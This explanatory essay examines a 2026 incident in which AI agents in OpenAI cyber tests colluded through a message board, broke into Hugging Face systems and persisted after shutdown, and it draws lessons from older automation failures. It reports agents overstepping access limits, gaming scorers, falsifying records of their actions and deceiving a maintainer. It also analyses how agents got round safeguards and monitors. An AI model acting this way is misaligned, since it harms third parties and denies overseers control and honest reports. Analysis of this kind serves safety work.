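The agents did not always cooperate well. One agent proposed a risky step and invited vetoes, then went ahead after about 40 seconds because nobody had objected. Human supervisors of automatic weapons have faced similar deadlines. On July 4, the agents also caused a cascade like those in earlier systems, using the software store so heavily that it went down.

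#### Acting in conditions never tested

Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Some may be extremely hard rather than impossible, but the link between unsolved tasks and misbehavior is strong.

Both the designers of ExploitGym and the engineers who planned Spain's load shedding for a shortage of electricity overlooked a condition. Load shedding disconnects customers whatever the cause, so anyone who had thought of an overvoltage could have predicted the result. It would have been much harder to predict that agents with impossible tasks would set up a message board with mailboxes, vetoes and digital signatures.

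Impossible tasks do not fully explain the agents' unsanctioned actions. Errors in AISI's setup made some runs look unsolvable by legitimate means, but agents also took such actions in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

#### Failure to shut down in time

OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the tests. An internal team noticed activity on an earlier message board in May. Responders traced a June 27 monitoring alert to agents communicating through the software store, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. The company took the store offline on July 5, after the outage, then made repairs and resumed its cyber tests on July 7. The leaders responsible for incidents had not understood the significance of the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to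 act on. Knight's staff had likewise ignored 97 emails that named the faulty function.

Once OpenAI wanted to stop, it had trouble finding everything it needed to shut down. On July 20 responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas used for messages. By July 23 staff had reported the whole model family shut down, but another version turned up on July 29. The company is now building a tool to halt tests across all its systems, similar to the single command Knight needed to disconnect its router.

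Agents left more behind than the router did. Some later agents used material from earlier ones to regain administrator access, so a group of runs could still have effects after it ended. The long delay, however, happened because people underestimated the alerts, and the published accounts do not attribute it to agents resisting a shutdown.

#### Competitive pressure to remove people

The evidence for competitive pressure is thinner. The incident reports show weaker pressures, but not an organization giving up human approval to keep pace with a rival. OpenAI considers working persistently for long periods crucial for complex tasks, and agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the message board. AISI had accepted open internet access as a reasonable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider it quickly enough as models improved. Wijk and colleagues delegated their reading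 to AI because they had six days on site. According to Tom's Guide, companies are racing to sell consumers more autonomous agents. That would resemble the race among high-frequency traders, but none of this shows that competition caused the July attack.

### Means that nobody asked for

Older systems also produced results that nobody had requested. In 2010, the fund company's program took about twenty minutes to complete a sale that would normally have taken hours. One way to distinguish this from choosing a new method is to see what the system does when its usual method is blocked. If the exchange had refused the program's orders, the program might have sent them again or stopped, but it would not have looked for another market to sell in unless a programmer had written it to do so.

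The agents did look elsewhere. In one case that Financiarul relays, a government website refused a model's request for data on hospital beds. The model kept trying until it got around the refusal, then downloaded 24 years of records. In a training task that OpenAI describes, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time stamp, but the page had no setting for the time. The agent took control of the underlying system, changed the time there and received a reward.

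In the older cases, people adapted while the machines kept applying whatever rules and settings they had. Sarao misled trading programs, the hackers behind Triton attacked safety controllers, supervisors at Buncefield found a way to free a stuck gauge, and Citigroup's traders kept changing a limit.

The behavior is still older than today's agents. In 2016 OpenAI described a program that played a boat-racing game by circling and hitting the same targets, which earned more points than finishing the race. The program had learned from rewards, so the case supports the view that fixed-rule systems lack this failure. It could exploit only a game, while the agents of 2026 could reach other people's accounts and servers.

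Fortune (2026) reports a milder view from Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. He may be right about the agent's aim, but an agent that does damage while pursuing a test score is a clear example of the pattern. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. One gave its reasons for continuing as "task impossible, peers doing it".

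Ethical objections occasionally changed what the agents did. One agent vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because the email would amount to manipulating a person, and the agent that had proposed it complied. But only three to six of the roughly 1,300 transcripts show an agent thinking of alerting a human, and none of those agents did so.

### Deceiving the overseers

Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, in which agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. Most of these were small trials. The agents reasoned about fooling the automatic scorer, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs that the agents were trying to hide from people.

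AISI's case is a clearer example of deceiving people. When somebody publicly questioned the agent's code, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. AISI is not sure whether the model was treating the maintainer as a real person or as part of a simulation. That affects what one can conclude about the model's intentions, if it has any, but the maintainer would have been at risk either way.

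A machine without goals can deceive its overseers if people design it to. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that could recognize an official emissions test and reduce pollution during it. Engineers chose the deception and wrote it into the software as a fixed rule. Mythos 5, by contrast, invented supporters for its code without anyone at AISI or Anthropic having written a rule telling it to.

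The finding that agents in the July attack rarely tried to deceive humans is less certain because it depends partly on a model that took part in the attack. The investigators read the transcripts mainly with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents. They noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

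The investigation also did not cover how training had produced the behavior or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. METR had earlier called for independent investigators to examine both questions after such incidents, The Decoder reports. OpenAI's report partly covers the first question, but outsiders have not checked its account.

### How much of this is new?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for continuity in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect people to control it with familiar methods such as audits, monitoring, restricted access, fail-safes and circuit breakers. Much of the July incident fits this view. A shared service had weaknesses, staff let a suspicious run continue, and OpenAI had no quick way to stop all its tests. OpenAI also found afterward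 that models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when it tested them with the instructions and software it uses for customers.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a system that pursued its goals recklessly would fail in minor uses before anyone trusted it with important ones. The model behind most of the July attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so in a sense it did fail early. But the harm occurred during the early test, which their argument does not allow for.

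*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), by Alan Chan and others, treats the change as one of degree. It describes a system as more agentic the less detailed its instructions need to be, the more directly it affects the world, the more it pursues goals, and the further ahead it plans. A relief valve affects the world very directly but has almost none of the other three properties. OpenAI's data fit this approach, because participation in the message board varied with how much reasoning each agent could do. However, the data come from one test and do not show whether a less capable model would have attacked Hugging Face less often or not at all.

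The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the flash crash as a warning in *Superintelligence* (2014). He pointed out that simple components can interact in unexpected ways, and that a program keeps following an instruction after the assumption behind it has failed. He also credited the automatic pause in Chicago, and concluded that some safety functions must be in place beforehand and act without waiting for a person. OpenAI's long delay in July supports that conclusion.

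*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and many co-authors, distinguishes three ways groups of AI systems can fail: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. The flash crash was closest to conflict, in which agents with different interests fail to cooperate. Firms that withdrew to protect themselves made the market worse for everyone. The message board was largely a case of collusion, in which agents cooperated against the wishes of the people running them. The flash crash is therefore a better guide to accidents among competing agents than to what happened in July.

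Others hold that goal-directedness changes the problem. Stuart Russell argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a machine with almost any fixed objective has reason to gather resources and to prevent people from switching it off, because both help it reach the objective. The July transcripts support the claim about resources but not the one about shutdown. In an automated classification of 100 agents that joined the attack, 66 showed a general interest in acquiring credentials or shared equipment. But several agents agreed to end their own runs early for the benefit of others.

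One of METR's investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" in a personal essay for the AI newsletter Planned Obsolescence. The attack did reveal a dangerous tendency before an agent had caused a catastrophe, but it is weaker evidence about agents that would resist their owners, because the agents involved were mostly trying to satisfy a grader.

### Safeguards against a system that searches

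Failure rates based on random faults no longer apply when an operator's own AI agent searches for a way around its restrictions. The Triton attackers created the same problem for the plant.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt gets past a barrier, and *n* the number of different attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

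1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

A router gets the same refusal however many times it sends the same forbidden order. The table's figures are illustrative and assume that *p* is 0.1%.

| Barriers | One attempt | 700 different attempts |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.1% | 50% |
| Two, which an attempt must pass together | 0.0001% | 0.07% |
| Two, which agents can defeat separately (700 attempts at each) | 0.0001% | 25% |

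OpenAI recommends several independent controls because attackers would have to defeat them all at once. The second row shows how strong that protection can be, but it depends on staff noticing and repairing the first breach before anyone starts on the next barrier. In July the agents posted their discoveries on the board and others built on them, which is closer to the third row.

#### Limits

A limit works on an agent if the agent cannot change it, as it would have on Knight's router. Each agent in July had a fixed budget for its work. Early on July 12, a large group of runs ended together, for reasons the investigators could not determine. These runs included the main coordinators of the attack, and activity fell sharply.

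Agents could still get around a limit on one agent by working as a group. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to another agent, which had the same task and a much larger budget, and which then directed hundreds of others. Citigroup's controls had the same gap in 2022, when they limited the sale of each stock but not of the whole basket. A limit on the total number of agents or their combined computing time would be harder to avoid.

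#### Pauses

The five-second trading pause in 2010 helped because new bids could arrive during it. OpenAI paused its cyber tests from about July 5 to July 7 and replaced the software store with a fresh copy, which erased the old messages, but agents were exchanging messages again within 20 hours of the first new runs. The main model had trained during a period when an earlier message board existed, and OpenAI thinks this probably made the idea more likely to recur. A pause protects against such agents only if people use it to change the agents or remove what they were exploiting.

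#### Independent trips and tests

Developers increasingly use one AI model to check another, but two models with similar training may miss the same faults, as two level gauges on one blocked pipe would. An AI grading the model that downloaded the hospital data marked some answers right and others wrong but did not consistently report the unauthorized access. Financiarul reported that in an incident on October 6, the checking model itself tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation's results.

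A person or a simple program outside the agents' reach is more likely to fail in different ways from the agents. The maintainer who refused the malicious code was an independent check of this kind, as was the network monitoring that alerted AISI. AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

Proof tests are also less useful for AI agents, which can pass by cheating. A valve that closes during a test can probably close in an emergency, because it has nothing to gain from passing. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The result was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400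 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures robust. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model had exploited bugs, extracted hidden solutions and tried to cover its tracks.

#### Stopping by default

Stopping when in doubt is the habit that carries over best, at least for tests, because ending a test does little harm. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff should pause a run if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The company is also working on ending evaluations automatically if nobody answers. On June 27 staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alert was false to keep it running.

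Half an hour is much longer than a shutdown valve takes to close. At July's average rate, the agents would have exchanged about 290 more messages in that time. Agents are also harder to stop safely when they do real work. An agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's patient records may leave them unusable, so its developers would first have to divide the job into steps that are safe to interrupt.
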